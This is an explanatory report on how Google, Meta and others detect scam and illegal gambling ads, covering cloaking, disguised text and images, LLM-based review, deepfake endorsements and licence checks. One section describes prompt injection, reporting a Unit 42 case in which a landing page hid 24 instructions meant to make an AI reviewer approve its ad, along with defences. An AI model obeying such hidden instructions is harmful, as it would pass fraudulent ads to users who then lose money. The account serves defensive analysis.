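Researchers tested the system over 21 days on 32,487 suspicious addresses. Phishing detectors performed up to 33.8% better on the pages it collected than on pages from a standard crawler in an American data centre. That crawler was easy to beat because cloaking software looks for visits from data centres. The system proposed 91 visitor profiles, compared with the 11 that Google's researchers used in 2016.

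The detection system took about 17 seconds to check each web address. At that speed, checking a million pages a day would require about 200 copies of the system running around the clock, which Google or Meta could easily afford. It would be harder to get a large supply of home and mobile connections in every country where fraudsters advertise, because a connection loses most of its value once it appears on a blocklist.

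A crawler may need more than a convincing address. To observe misbehaving ads inside phone apps, researchers for *When Ad Networks Misbehave* (2026) had to copy the profiles of real devices and invent a history of use for each one, because some ads behave normally when they detect a test environment. Fraudsters can respond to each such improvement in crawling by adding another check.

Platforms still have some hope of curbing cloaking, because fraudsters also lose customers when checks get stricter. Invernizzi and colleagues expected cloaking to become harder to detect and, for the same reason, less profitable. Meta says its latest AI tools help it analyse cloaking and reject such ads more quickly, but doesn't say how many they catch.

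The alternative is to check the page in the user's browser. Invernizzi and colleagues proposed attaching a short digest of the reviewed page to the ad's link. The browser would compare the digest with the page that loaded and warn the user if they differed greatly. In a second version, the browser would send its own digest to the platform anonymously, and the platform would investigate mismatches. *Client-Side Zero-Shot LLM Inference for Comprehensive In-Browser URL Analysis* (2025) has a language model examine the page inside the user's session.

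This looks like the strongest answer to cloaking in principle, because a fraudulent site loses little by blocking a crawler but has to admit the customers it wants to defraud. In practice, the digest must not reveal any private information a page may contain, and frequently updated sites would set off false alarms. A dishonest competitor could also send in fake reports to get a rival's ads removed, although the researchers thought that limits on reporting and a majority vote would mostly prevent this. Google is well placed to try the method because it also makes the Chrome browser.

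### Checking again, and listening to users

Rechecking ads after approval catches landing pages that have been swapped, and it requires no new technology. The workload grows with the number of live ads and the frequency of the checks, so a platform would sensibly concentrate on new accounts and risky categories. However, an ad that runs for only a few hours may reach enough users to succeed before the second check.

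The websites behind the ads last longer than the ads themselves. *ctrlaltdeceive quantifying user exposure to online scams* (2025) tracked visits to more than 414,000 scam domains and found that they stayed online for a median of 11 days after appearing in the data. At least 13.3% of the recorded visits followed an ad. If a platform rechecks one ad too late, it can still stop others that lead to the same site by blocking the site as well as the ad.

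Users see the real page without any effort by the platform, so their reports are valuable against cloaking. Google relies on reports from the publishers whose sites carry its ads, because a publisher can't look up a cloaked ad's real destination in Google's review tool. It asks them for an unedited screenshot, which may contain watermarks that identify the source of the ad. The screenshot also helps because an employee who opens the reported link may see a harmless page, such as a recipe blog, and reject a valid complaint.

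Reports come after people have already seen the scam, and platforms don't always act on them. Gen reported scam ads to Meta and later found several still running. *ReDence* (2026) reported 4,042 scam sites to browser protection services, and within a week Google Safe Browsing, which supplies Chrome's warnings, went from covering 16.3% of them to 33.0%. Some of that increase would probably have happened without the reports, and two thirds of the sites still had no warning.

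Researchers at New York University and Radboud University reported a Google ad that led to a domain linked with a known malware campaign, according to Help Net Security's *Scareware ads keep running on Google’s transparency tool, even after they’re reported*. Google removed the ad, but 41 others for the same domain kept running. Cloaking can't explain why those ads stayed up, since Google already had enough evidence to remove the first one.

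Blocking the domain would have stopped all 42, but the people behind them would soon have switched to another, because fraudsters change domains often and buy them in bulk. Infoblox found that one group registered hundreds of .com addresses in October 2025, when a registrar was selling them for $6.88 each.

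## Disguising the text, images and video of an ad

A fraudster who can't hide the real ad from the reviewer can still alter it so that the classifier misjudges it. Customers must still understand the offer, so the alteration has to exploit a difference between how people and software interpret an ad.

### Respelled words and redrawn logos

Keyword filters look for exact strings of characters, so they miss altered spellings that people can still read, such as "guaranteed" with a full stop in the middle or one letter swapped for a lookalike from another alphabet. Email spammers learned to exploit this more than 20 years ago. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) describes how spammers broke up suspicious words with punctuation and added words typical of legitimate mail. The added words worked because simple statistical filters sum the evidence from each word and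 count harmless words as evidence that a message is legitimate, so enough harmless text could outweigh an unchanged sales pitch.

Platforms can undo most respelling. Software can convert lookalike letters to a standard form before classifying the text, or it can read the words from an image of the finished ad. Reading the image also picks up sales pitches that fraudsters have moved into a picture, which a classifier that checks only the ad's text fields would miss.

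Classifiers that compare images tend to rely on impostors copying a brand's logo faithfully. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, tested seven such systems on a collection of 451,000 real phishing pages. Performance was 20.7% lower than on the curated collections used in earlier research. One phishing page showed Facebook's name in capitals and a different typeface, which could still fool a visitor. Other pages had no logo, so the logo-matching systems had nothing to compare.

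One older system in the test flagged 93% of the honest pages but only 78% of the phishing pages. The others also had trouble when brands redesigned their logos, because the systems' reference pictures went out of date. The test used phishing pages rather than ads, but an ad that uses a bank's name poses much the same problem. Ji and colleagues recommend combining image comparison with text recognition, which should catch the capitals.

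### What Twitter missed in 2022

Disguised and undisguised ads ran side by side on Twitter (now X) in the second half of 2022. Twitter allowed sexual content in ordinary posts but banned it in ads. In *Auditing the Compliance and Enforcement of Twitter's Advertising Policy*, Vekaria, Shafiq and Zannettou (2024) collected a random 1% of all tweets from July to December and found 34,606 ads. They scored the text with a Google classifier for abusive and explicit language, then checked the flagged ads by hand. About 38% of the ads broke the ban. Two weeks after collecting each ad, they looked for it again, and about 63% of the violating ads were gone. Twitter had probably removed most of those, but advertisers can also delete their own ads.

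Some of the surviving ads contained a pornographic video with a still image laid over it. People could make out the video because they easily separate a moving scene from a fixed pattern in front of it, but the researchers thought Twitter's software might classify it as harmless. Such software may treat whatever fills most of the frame as the main content. The researchers never saw Twitter remove an ad that used this kind of trick.

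The researchers' own classifier relied on explicit words, so it gave low scores to ads that replaced them with double meanings human readers understood. The true share of violating ads was therefore probably a little above 38%. Advertising a get-rich-quick scheme as a course in financial independence exploits the same weakness. Google trains its models on staff decisions about hard cases, according to its *How automation is used in content moderation*. That should help with coded wording that many advertisers share, but only after staff have recognised it.

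About 64% of the ads that Twitter left up used no coded language. They followed one template, a full stop and then a string of sexual keywords, which an ordinary keyword filter could have caught. Twitter removed many other ads with the same pattern.

Enforcement also varied by language. Twitter removed 24% of the violating ads in Arabic, 21% of those in Indonesian and under 3% of those in Japanese. Judging from the counts for those three languages, it removed roughly 70% or more of the English ones. Poor coverage of Japanese is a failure of detection, but leaving up near-copies of ads that Twitter had already removed looks more like a failure to use information it had. These were sexual ads on a platform that was changing owners, so they are a poor guide to the number of investment scams on other platforms today. They do show that an ad can stay up without being cleverly disguised.

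### Many versions of one ad

Inconsistent enforcement gives fraudsters a reason to submit the same ad many times with small changes. Wallace and Dogra (2024), in *Advertiser Content Understanding via LLMs for Google Ads Safety*, write that bad advertisers do this to Google "in the hope that some will get through". A classifier that judges each ad separately doesn't account for repeated attempts. If it catches 95% of scam ads and its errors are independent, a ring that submits 50 versions has a 92% chance of getting at least one approved.

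A classifier that catches one version of an ad will usually catch near-copies too, so its errors on them are not really independent. The ring therefore needs versions that differ in ways that affect the classifier's decision. Making them used to take a designer some work, but generative AI can now supply new pictures and wording at almost no cost.

The platform can give the same verdict to every ad in a group of near-copies, and it can also judge the advertiser. Fifty slightly different offers from a week-old account are suspicious even if each would pass review on its own. Wallace and Dogra built a profile of each advertiser from its ads, web domains and targeting, then had a language model judge whether that advertiser was likely to break a given policy. The method wrongly flagged 65% fewer advertisers and caught about as many violators as before. Google could use this improvement to flag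 fewer honest firms, or it could lower its threshold to catch more violators at the previous error rate.

### What a disguise costs

Every disguise so far risks losing customers. Dalvi and colleagues made this cost the centre of their theory, which treats classification as a game between a classifier and an adversary. The adversary starts with a message *x* that the classifier would block and looks for the cheapest altered version *x′* that would pass. The cost of the changes is *W*(*x*, *x′*), and the adversary gains Δ*U* if the message gets through. So the adversary makes the changes only if

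*W*(*x*, *x′*) < Δ*U*

In an invented example, a scam ad scores 9 and the platform blocks ads that score 5 or more. The fraudster can make any of three changes.

| Change to the ad | Reduction in score | Cost in lost customers |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the promise of guaranteed returns | 3 | $200 |
| Replace the photograph of a sports car | 2 | $100 |
| Remove the invitation to a private chat | 4 | $600 |

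The cheapest way to pass review is to make the first two changes, which bring the score down to 4 for $300. If the platform lowers its threshold to 3, the fraudster must drop both the promise and the chat invitation, at a cost of $800. A ring that expects to earn $500 from the ad would profit from disguising it under the old threshold but lose money under the new one, even though it could still fool the classifier.

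The model assumes that each side knows the other's costs and that the adversary knows exactly how the classifier works. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek called such perfect knowledge unrealistic and studied how an attacker could learn enough about a classifier to get past it. They found efficient ways to do this for simple classifiers that add up weighted evidence. Fraudsters on Google or Meta can learn from each approval and rejection.

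An attacker who has a copy of the model can do much better. A gradient-based attack calculates which small changes to an image will move the model's score fastest, and the altered image can look unchanged to a person. *AdVersarial* (Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues, 2018) used such attacks against seven systems that recognise ads so that browsers can hide them, and succeeded against all seven. But ad-blocking software runs on the user's own computer, where anyone can inspect it, while Google and Meta run ad review on their own servers. The task in the study was also harder than a fraud ring's, because it required disguising particular ads, whereas a ring whose ad fails can write a different one.

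This may be why gradient-based attacks seem rare outside laboratories. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) cites "abundant real-world evidence" that attackers "use simple tactics" against machine-learning systems. The team included a researcher at Meta and published screenshots of 100 phishing pages that had evaded detection. This evidence is limited because defenders can count only the attacks they notice, and a misspelled brand name is much easier to notice than a few altered pixels. Still, a fraudster whose simple method works has little reason to learn a harder one.

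*Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) tested whether such simple disguises also fool people. It used phishing pages that a security company's detector had scored too low to block but too high to pass, and had therefore sent to staff. Most looked badly made. The researchers showed some of the pages to 126 people without mentioning phishing. Most participants recognised the crude pages, but the best-made ones fooled most participants, including people who worked in IT. A crude disguise therefore loses the fraudster some victims, as the theory predicts, but some fraudsters avoid this by making better disguises.

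The study also mentions a security company that recorded more than 9,000 evasions in one month. Draganovic and colleagues attribute so many misses to companies tuning their detectors to avoid false alarms. Some evasions that look like skilful disguise may therefore be ordinary attempts that scored just below a detection threshold that was set high.

### How language models entered ad review

Large language models can recognise a reworded promise of easy money without a list of forbidden phrases, and many can also interpret images. At first they were too expensive to use on every ad. *Scaling Up LLM Reviews for Google Ads Content Moderation* (Qiao, Dogra and colleagues, 2024) describes how Google dealt with this cost for image ads under its policy on sexual content.

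Google began with 400 million images from 30 days of advertising. It selected those that resembled known violations or came from accounts with a record of them, then removed duplicates and took a varied sample. That left about 400,000 images, which a language model classified using questions that policy experts had written and tested, such as whether an image contained sexually suggestive content. Google then applied the model's labels to near-identical images, which doubled the number of ads marked as violations. It also used the new labels to find candidates for the next round.

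The system found roughly twice as many violating images as an older model and was right more often when it flagged one. It helped remove more than 15% of the impressions (times an ad was shown to someone) from image ads that broke the policy. Most of those impressions evidently remained or were removed by other checks.

Copying verdicts makes small edits much less useful, because a slightly altered image gets the verdict of the one it resembles. A mistaken approval could spread in the same way. The selection stage was probably a bigger weakness, because older methods that needed less computing power chose the images for the language model based on their resemblance to past violations. A new kind of scam from an account with no past violations might never have reached the language model, which was best able to detect it.

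Google has since made its models quicker to update. Rodriguez (2025), in *Our 2024 Ads Safety Report shows how we use AI*, reports that the company made more than 50 improvements to its language models in 2024. Some of these helped Google detect fraud during account setup, using signs such as illegitimate payment details, which an advertiser can't hide by rewording an ad.

Two Google papers address the delay between a new trick and a classifier trained to catch it. In *Google Ads Content Moderation with RAG* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), a language model looks up relevant examples as it judges an ad, so Google can begin enforcing against a new type of violation within days. In *Zero-Shot Image Moderation in Google Ads with LLM-Assisted Textual Descriptions* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), software compares each image with written descriptions of what the policy forbids. Staff can cover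 a new violation by describing it, without first collecting thousands of labelled pictures.

Meta's moderation team trained language models by rewarding correct verdicts. PPC Land reported that in tests on three kinds of policy violation, a few hundred examples were often enough to match conventional training on tens of thousands. If the method works as well for scam ads, a fraud ring will have much less time to profit from a trick before Meta can train a model to recognise it.

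By the end of 2025 Google's Gemini models were central to its ad review. Google says the models can spot malicious content "even when it's designed to evade detection". That is believable for older disguises, such as respelled words, a pitch moved into a picture or a familiar scam in new wording, because a model that understands the offer should recognise it in any of these forms. The model has less of an advantage when an ad is misleading only because of a fact that isn't in it. Google hasn't published how well the models perform once fraudsters have had time to adapt.

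### A public test on covert ads

Outsiders can't run Google's system, but they can test similar models on similar material. *CHASM* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models that handle both text and images on 4,992 posts from RedNote, a Chinese social network where people share shopping tips and travel advice. Of these posts, 612 were covert ads, paid promotions written to look like ordinary posts. Another 1,127 were honest posts about products, which made the test harder.

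The table applies the published error rates to 1,000 posts with the same mix, 123 covert ads and 877 other posts.

| Model | Covert ads caught | Covert ads missed | Other posts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 103 | 20 | 119 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 113 | 10 | 302 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, before extra training | 46 | 77 | 52 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, after extra training | 90 | 33 | 25 |

GPT-4o had the best overall score of any model without special training or worked examples, yet more than half the posts it flagged were ordinary ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught nearly all the offending posts but also flagged a third of the ordinary ones. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that anyone can download, wrongly flagged far fewer posts than either after training on labelled RedNote posts. Platforms have a huge number of past decisions to train on, so their own classifiers may well do better than a general-purpose model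 with no further training.

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones would probably score higher. Better models won't remove all the difficulty, though, because people also find these posts hard to judge. Single annotators were right on 78% of test questions with agreed answers, and accuracy rose to 94% when three people voted on the posts about products. Whether a post is a covert ad depends on whether a brand paid the author, and the post may contain no sign of payment.

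Some signs of an ad appear outside the main post. After extra training, Qwen most often erred by missing a clue in the comments, such as a shopping link. An advertiser can add that comment after the post has passed review, so Zheng and colleagues suggest judging posts again as the discussion develops. Investment scams that advertise an innocent-looking chat group are similar, since the incriminating material appears later and elsewhere.

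### Borrowed faces

Fake celebrity endorsements used to depend on stolen photographs and clips. Platforms could keep copies of known fakes and block any ad that matched, assuming fraudsters would reuse them. With generative AI, fraudsters can make a new video for each ad, showing a familiar television presenter appearing to recommend an investment fund by name.

Platforms can use a classifier to detect AI-made video, but it may miss the output of new video generators because its training examples come from existing ones. Honest advertisers also use AI, so showing that a video is synthetic doesn't prove that the ad is fraudulent.

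Face matching avoids both problems. Software compares the face in an ad with reference photographs of people whom fraudsters like to imitate, so it doesn't matter how the fraudster made the video. A more convincing fake is easier to match because it looks more like the real person. A ring that blurs the likeness to escape the software also makes the endorsement less persuasive, which is a high cost in the terms of Dalvi and colleagues.

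The doubling Meta reported from its own tests of face matching supports this reasoning. It also implies that Meta's earlier system missed more than half of the fakes the company can now find.

A face match identifies the person in an ad but doesn't show whether they agreed to appear. Footballers and actors endorse lawful betting companies and brokers, so the platform needs other evidence before it blocks the ad. It could ask the celebrity or their agent, or look for other signs of fraud in the account and the landing page.

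Even a very accurate face-matching system would produce many false matches if a platform used it on every ad. Suppose it compares each face with 10,000 celebrities and wrongly matches one pair in a million. An honest ad with a single unknown face would have about a 1% chance of matching somebody, and 10 million such ads would produce about 100,000 false matches. A platform could sensibly check only ads that already look suspicious, but it would then miss fakes that don't.

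Face matching also depends on having reference photographs of the person being impersonated, so it can protect a president or a film star more easily than a local doctor or a popular financial blogger. It can't detect an expert whom a ring has invented, though an invented expert is less persuasive than a famous one.

### Hidden instructions to an AI reviewer

Language models have a weakness that keyword filters don't. They receive their instructions and the material under review as a single stream of text, and they can't reliably distinguish the two. In a prompt injection, someone places text in that material in the hope that the model will treat it as an instruction. The reviewer's designers assumed that everything on a landing page would serve as evidence, but the page can also contain sentences addressed to the model.

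In December 2025, Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported finding a web page whose code contained 24 separate attempts to persuade an AI reviewer to approve its ad. The page sold "military" sunglasses with a fake discount and invented reader comments. Shoppers wouldn't have noticed the attempts, because the text was invisible on screen or concealed in the code. Whoever wrote the page had labelled the different methods, as if working through a list, which suggests they didn't know which would work, if any.

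There is no good evidence that any of these attacks worked. Unit 42 says it is "not aware of any confirmed real-world instances" of one succeeding against a deployed ad-checking system. The heading above the case uses the word "bypass", which makes it easy to mistake the attempt for a success. Unit 42 didn't identify a platform that had reviewed the page, let alone one whose ad-checking system had followed the page's instructions.

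Attempts to get past AI moderation made up 9.5% of the intentions that Unit 42 identified in the hidden instructions it detected, according to its text, or 5.5% according to its chart. Both figures come only from pages that already contained such instructions, many of them jokes or protests against automated data collection, so neither is an estimate of how many ads contain them. One of the pages posed as the official Indian site of a popular betting brand, with text in its footer telling AI systems to recommend it. The text was meant to mislead AI search tools, not ad reviewers, but an unlicensed casino might use this tactic for much the same reasons it would try to get past ad review.

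Prompt injection appeals to fraudsters because shoppers can't see the inserted instruction, so it leaves the sales pitch intact, whereas misspelled words and blurred faces make an ad less persuasive. If the theory is right, fraudsters should keep trying prompt injection even if it rarely works.

Developers have made newer models more resistant, partly by marking untrusted text as separate from the model's instructions and training on known attacks. Unit 42 thinks these measures help only to some extent and recommends building further protection into the system's design. For instance, a platform could have the model judge a screenshot of the page as a shopper would see it, which leaves out most hidden text. It could also weigh the model's verdict alongside signals that the wording of a landing page can't change, such as the age of the advertiser's account and the name on its payment card.

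Hidden messages to an ad reviewer can also expose the fraudster. Honest websites contain plenty of invisible text, including menus and descriptions for blind users, but an honest shop has no reason to secretly tell a reviewer that its page has already passed. A simple filter can search for such messages before the language model reads the page, and a platform that finds 24 of them has little need to examine the sunglasses being advertised.

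## Ads whose legality cannot be read from the ad

An online casino's ad can be illegal even if it uses no cloaking, respelled words or hidden instructions. For example, an ad that shows a slot machine, offers 50 free spins and links to a working casino may be legal or illegal depending on who is advertising and where.

| Advertiser | Audience | Is the ad lawful? |
|---|---|---|
| Casino with a British licence | Adults in Great Britain | Yes, if it follows the advertising rules |
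| Casino with no British licence | Adults in Great Britain | No |
| Casino with a British licence | Adults in Australia | No, because online slots are illegal there |
| Casino with a British licence | Adults in France | No, because online casinos are illegal there |

The Australian entry follows guidance from ACMA, the country's communications regulator. The French entry relies on a statement by the lottery group FDJ United, quoted in *FDJ takes Meta to court over adverts promoting illegal online casinos* (Evans, 2026).

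A classifier that sees only the ad and its landing page can't distinguish a licensed casino in Britain from an unlicensed one whose ad and page look the same. Suppose unlicensed casinos run 30% of these lookalike ads. The most accurate score a classifier could give any of them is a 30% chance of being unlicensed. Setting the blocking threshold below 30% would block the licensed casinos too, while setting it higher would let every unlicensed casino through. More training data won't help, but the regulator's list of licence holders would separate the two groups, provided the advertisers are who they claim to be.

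An ad's legality can also depend on who sees it. SBC News (2025) reported that Vietnam, Malaysia and Egypt forbid locals to gamble but allow foreigners to. A platform would need to know each user's nationality to follow such a law exactly. Meta avoids the problem by refusing online gambling ads in all three countries.

### Casinos "not on GamStop"

The British regulator complains mainly about ads that are much easier to judge. GamStop is a national scheme that lets people bar themselves from online gambling for a set period. Licensed operators must take part, and operators outside the scheme may not target British customers, according to RPC's *UK Gambling Commission warns social media platforms over illegal gambling ads*. Some unlicensed casinos advertise that they are "not on GamStop" to attract gamblers who have tried to stop. When such an ad targets British users, it strongly suggests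 that the casino has no licence.

Tim Miller, an executive director of the Gambling Commission, discussed these ads at an industry conference in January. Miller (2026), in *ICE Barcelona 2026*, said that Meta, by claiming to remove illegal ads when notified, implied that it didn't otherwise know about them, and he called this "simply false". Anyone can search for the phrase in Meta's ad library, its public database of ads, and see which casinos are paying to use it. When the Commission raised this with Meta, the company suggested that the Commission use AI tools to find and report the ads.

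Meta told Reuters that it promptly removed ads that broke its gambling policies once it had identified them, and that it was using the Commission's reports to improve its detection (Sandle, 2026, *Meta 'turning a blind eye' to illegal gambling ads*).

Miller is right that Meta could have found the ads. Searching for one phrase needs no machine learning, and a human reviewer could deal with the few honest ads that would match, such as a charity's warning. Casinos could respell the phrase, but they can't easily drop it, because it is the reason a self-excluded gambler would click. Miller also suggested that Meta was happy to take criminals' money, but a search of the ad library can't establish that. He gave no figures for the number of ads or their revenue.

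Other unlicensed casinos are harder to recognise. Pierce (2025), the Commission's director of enforcement, says in *Confronting the threat* that many imitate legitimate businesses. He also describes sites that change their display depending on the visitor's device, and gambling content embedded in unrelated websites. His staff sometimes try to buy from a site to find out whether it serves British customers. A completed purchase is better evidence than the text on the page, but identity and payment checks make these tests difficult, and the Commission can't review every site.

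The Commission has had more success with search engines. It reported 327,964 web addresses to them between April and December 2025, and they had removed 62% by the time Miller spoke. Pierce reports that British use of 160 sites targeted for enforcement fell 32% after three months, though he warns that some of the gambling probably moved elsewhere.

### Countries where Meta accepts no online gambling ads

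Meta refuses all online gambling ads in India, Indonesia and Thailand, and advertisers tell it which countries they want to target, so it doesn't need licence records to enforce its rules there.

Rest of World, which covers technology outside the West, searched Meta's ad library in December 2025 and still found gambling ads in at least 13 of the 18 countries then on Meta's list (Meta has since added Cambodia). At least 140 were running in India, which had banned real-money online gambling and its promotion that August. In Thailand, three pages ran more than 500 ads in one day for a single casino site. Abrar, writing for the fact-checking group Dismislab, studied gambling pages, at least 62 of which were run from Bangladesh. One page had at least 1,379 ads on a single day.

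Many of the pages that Rest of World found used fake addresses and ran their ads for only six to eight hours. A short campaign can end before complaints or later checks stop it, but its ads must already have passed their first review. The short runs therefore don't explain why Meta approved hundreds of ads for one casino in a country where it accepts no such ads. The library rarely shows whom these ads target or how much they cost, so outsiders can't tell how many people saw them.

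People who report illegal gambling ads to Meta say their complaints have achieved little. The Philippine group Digital Pinoys told Rest of World that it had given Meta details of more than 300 websites behind such ads and that Meta had taken down six. Malaysia's government has sent Meta more than 120,000 removal requests over illegal gambling. Its communications minister, Fahmi Fadzil, wants Meta to block the credit cards that pay for these ads and says the company has refused. Blocking cards seems sensible, since advertisers can open a new page more easily than they can get a new card.

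Licensed gambling companies in Europe make similar complaints. Meta removed 11% of the gambling ads that the Dutch trade association VNLOK flagged in May (IBTimes UK, *Meta Removed Just 11 Per Cent of Illegal Gambling Ads in May*, 2026). In June, VNLOK decided to take Meta to court (Wong, *Dutch trade association sues Meta over surge in illegal gambling ads*, 2026). In November, it also asked the European Commission for a formal investigation (Tupikova, *VNLOK Files DSA Complaint Against Meta Over Gambling Ads*, 2026). VNLOK represents companies that compete with unlicensed casinos, so it has a reason to flag even doubtful ads, and the 11% covers a single month.

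FDJ United has sued Meta in France over ads that use its brands to promote online casinos. Some of the ads imitate its shops or the front pages of well-known newspapers. According to Evans, the company says it reported 226 new items in four days in May, many of them identical or similar to posts it had already flagged. A classifier might not be able to detect whether FDJ had approved the first of these ads, but FDJ could tell Meta that it hadn't. Meta then needed only to compare new ads with the ones FDJ had reported, much as Google copies verdicts between near-identical images.

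Meta therefore already had the facts it needed to refuse many of these ads, which is evidence against the idea that they ran because it lacked information. But journalists and trade bodies usually find ads by searching for gambling terms or familiar brands, so they mostly find the obvious ones. Their counts would seldom include an unlicensed casino that copies a licensed rival's ad in a country where online casinos are legal. A study for the European Commission did conclude that platforms' ad systems may let unlicensed operators advertise without a licence check, according to Tupikova (2026), in *EU Scams Study Says Ad Systems Can Reach Unlicensed Gambling*.

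### Casinos that look like games or news sites

Meta treats a slots game as gambling only if players pay something of value to enter and can win something of value. If the coins they win are worthless, it is a "social casino game", and its maker can advertise it to adults in most countries without authorisation. An ad showing spinning reels and a heap of gold coins could be for either kind of game.

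Even examining the game itself may not show whether Meta's gambling rules apply. They apply if players can sell their virtual prizes to one another for money, including on outside markets, so a reviewer might have to look for a website where people trade the prizes.

Some advertisers disguise gambling ads as ads for other products. In Indonesia, where all gambling is illegal, AFP found dozens of paid ads on Meta's platforms that appeared to promote video games or treatments for conditions such as diabetes but sent users to betting sites. One account ran 49 ads titled "Pomegranate: The Exotic Red Fruit Rich in Benefits", according to AFP's *Gambling ads target Indonesian Meta users despite ban*. Meta removed nearly two dozen ads after AFP sent it a sample.

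The pomegranate ads are an ordinary disguise, and a reviewer who reached the betting site would know they broke the rules. But the disguise also lets the advertiser avoid other checks, because a platform has no reason to ask a fruit seller for a gambling licence or to hide a video game from children. One Indonesian gamer told AFP she suspected the ads were aimed at people who like games, so children could see them too.

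Betting companies' lookalike news sites in India are harder to review, because the link leads to news. In October 2022, India's Ministry of Information and Broadcasting warned publishers in its *Advisory on Advertisements of Online Betting Platforms* (2022) that offshore betting companies were advertising news sites with logos "strikingly similar" to the companies' own. Other sites posed as professional sports blogs. Newslaundry (2022) gave the example of "Breaking by Parimatch News", a show on a sports channel's YouTube page that carries the name of a betting brand. A viewer who remembers the name can search for it later and find the bookmaker, so the ad works without linking to a betting site.

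Here the ad doesn't show the connection between the news brand and the bookmaker. A platform could find many such connections by comparing names and logos with a list of betting brands. According to Storyboard18's *Govt warns digital publishers, channels and OTT platforms against online betting ads*, the government also flagged an advertiser called 1XBAT. That name differs by one letter from that of the bookmaker 1xBet. The comparison would work less well for a new brand, or for a sports site whose name doesn't resemble its owner's.

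Surrogate ads, which promote a lookalike brand in place of the bookmaker, may now be a small share of India's illegal betting ads. The Advertising Standards Council of India (ASCI), the industry's self-regulator, counted 4,575 direct ads for illegal betting and only three surrogate ads between April and September 2025, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Illegal Betting Ads Continue to Violate Ad Norms*. A bookmaker that can run thousands of direct ads has little need to invent a brand such as a newspaper. The true number of surrogates is probably higher, because they are harder to recognise.

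In the year to March 2026, offshore betting accounted for 6,933 of the 11,581 cases that ASCI reviewed, according to ASCI's *Offshore betting and realty emerge as most violative sectors* (2026). Meta's platforms accounted for about 80% of the digital violations. ASCI found 93% of its cases through its own monitoring, so Meta's share partly reflects where ASCI chose to look.

### Paying influencers instead of platforms

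A casino can pay an influencer instead of buying an ad from the platform. The influencer publishes an ordinary post, which the platform normally puts through ad review only if someone pays to promote it. For the same reason, a licence check on advertisers wouldn't cover the post.

Regulators have begun to pursue the influencers themselves. In July ACMA formally warned Jamie Mullarkey, an Australian mixed martial arts fighter, for promoting an illegal offshore gambling service in sponsored Instagram posts and linking to it from his profile (ACMA, *Mixed martial arts fighter warned for promoting illegal online gambling site*, 2026). SBC News (2026) reported that ACMA member Carolyn Lidgerwood said it was the regulator's first action against an influencer for breaking online gambling rules. Mullarkey avoided a heavier penalty partly because he promptly ended the sponsorship and removed the material.

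Punishing influencers may work better than pursuing offshore casinos. An influencer usually lives within reach of the local courts and has a reputation to protect. Influencers also can't change their names every week without losing their audience. AFP reported that Indonesian police arrested at least 85 influencers in a year for promoting online betting, which carries a maximum sentence of ten years in prison.

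Advertising is a small part of some regulators' work. ACMA made 56 breach findings under Australia's online gambling law between April and June 2026, and only two concerned advertising, according to its *Action on interactive gambling and gambling advertising* (2026). The other 54 were for providing illegal gambling services.

Platforms could do more with the reports they receive. Meta failed to act on nearly a dozen reports about an influencer with 820,000 Instagram followers who promoted an offshore crypto casino to Australians, according to The Guardian's *Australian influencer’s illegal crypto gambling ads permitted by Meta*. In India, ASCI identified 854 influencer violations between April and December 2025, and some of the accounts posted only offshore betting content. Such accounts are much easier to judge than a single sponsored post from an athlete.

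In India, a platform can lose its legal immunity for users' posts if the government notifies it of unlawful material and it doesn't remove the material quickly, according to the Ministry of Information and Broadcasting's *Advisory on Celebrity/Influencer Endorsements and Advertisements* (2024). This gives platforms some reason to respond to notices, but they can satisfy the rule by waiting for a notice before acting.

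### Checking the licence before the ad runs

In 2024 the Brazilian federal government's lawyers gave Meta 48 hours to remove ads for illegal betting sites, according to the legal publication Migalhas. A 2026 ordinance requires anyone who publishes or promotes a betting ad to first confirm that the operator is on the official list of authorised companies (SBC News, 2026). The duty covers platforms, advertising agencies, influencers and affiliates, so on paper, advertisers can no longer avoid the check by paying an influencer directly.

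A computer can look up a name on a list in a fraction of a second, but the rest of an authorisation check is harder. The platform first has to recognise that the ad is for a regulated product, or it never asks for a licence. It then has to find out which company is behind the ad and whether its licence covers that product in the country where the ad is shown. Google restricted 123.9 million gambling ads in 2025, so software would have to do most of this checking.

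Authorisation checks therefore still depend on classifiers, but they make the classifier's mistakes less harmful. Suppose a platform receives 100,000 ads that appear to be for games, and 1,000 of them are really for unlicensed casinos. At a high threshold, the classifier flags 600 casino ads and 500 honest ones. At a lower threshold, it flags 900 casino ads and 5,000 honest ones. Blocking another 4,500 honest ads to stop another 300 casino ads would be hard to defend, but asking honest advertisers to confirm that players can't win money would only be a nuisance. Some casinos would lie, but reviewers could concentrate on 5,900 ads instead of 100,000.

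Meta has tightened its check slightly. Its policy used to let a company with authorisation for one country and one type of gambling advertise in any other supported country where it was licensed or otherwise allowed to operate. Now the company must declare its intention before it targets a new country. This gives Meta a chance to look for the right licence, although the declaration doesn't prove that the company has one.

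### Financial registers and the firms that imitate them

Google has checked British financial advertisers against the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) register since 2021, though some are exempt. It later extended financial verification to other countries, including Australia and Singapore.

Finance suits this kind of check because regulators already publish detailed registers. The FCA's register lists the activities each firm may carry out, so a platform can see that an insurance broker has no permission to sell contracts for difference. A fake investment fund with an invented name fails the check immediately, even if its website is convincing.

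The obvious response is to borrow a real firm's name. The FCA uses the term "clone firm" for a fraudster that copies the name, address or registration number of an authorised company. If the platform checks only whether the company is on the register, the clone passes, because the company exists and has the right permissions. The platform also has to establish that the advertiser is acting for that company, for example by contacting it through the details on the register. (Identity checks on advertisers are meant to close the same gap.)

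British law also lets an authorised firm take responsibility for smaller companies that sell on its behalf, known as appointed representatives. If a platform required the ad buyer to match the authorised firm exactly, it would turn away some of these honest sellers, but a looser match would make it easier for clones to pass.

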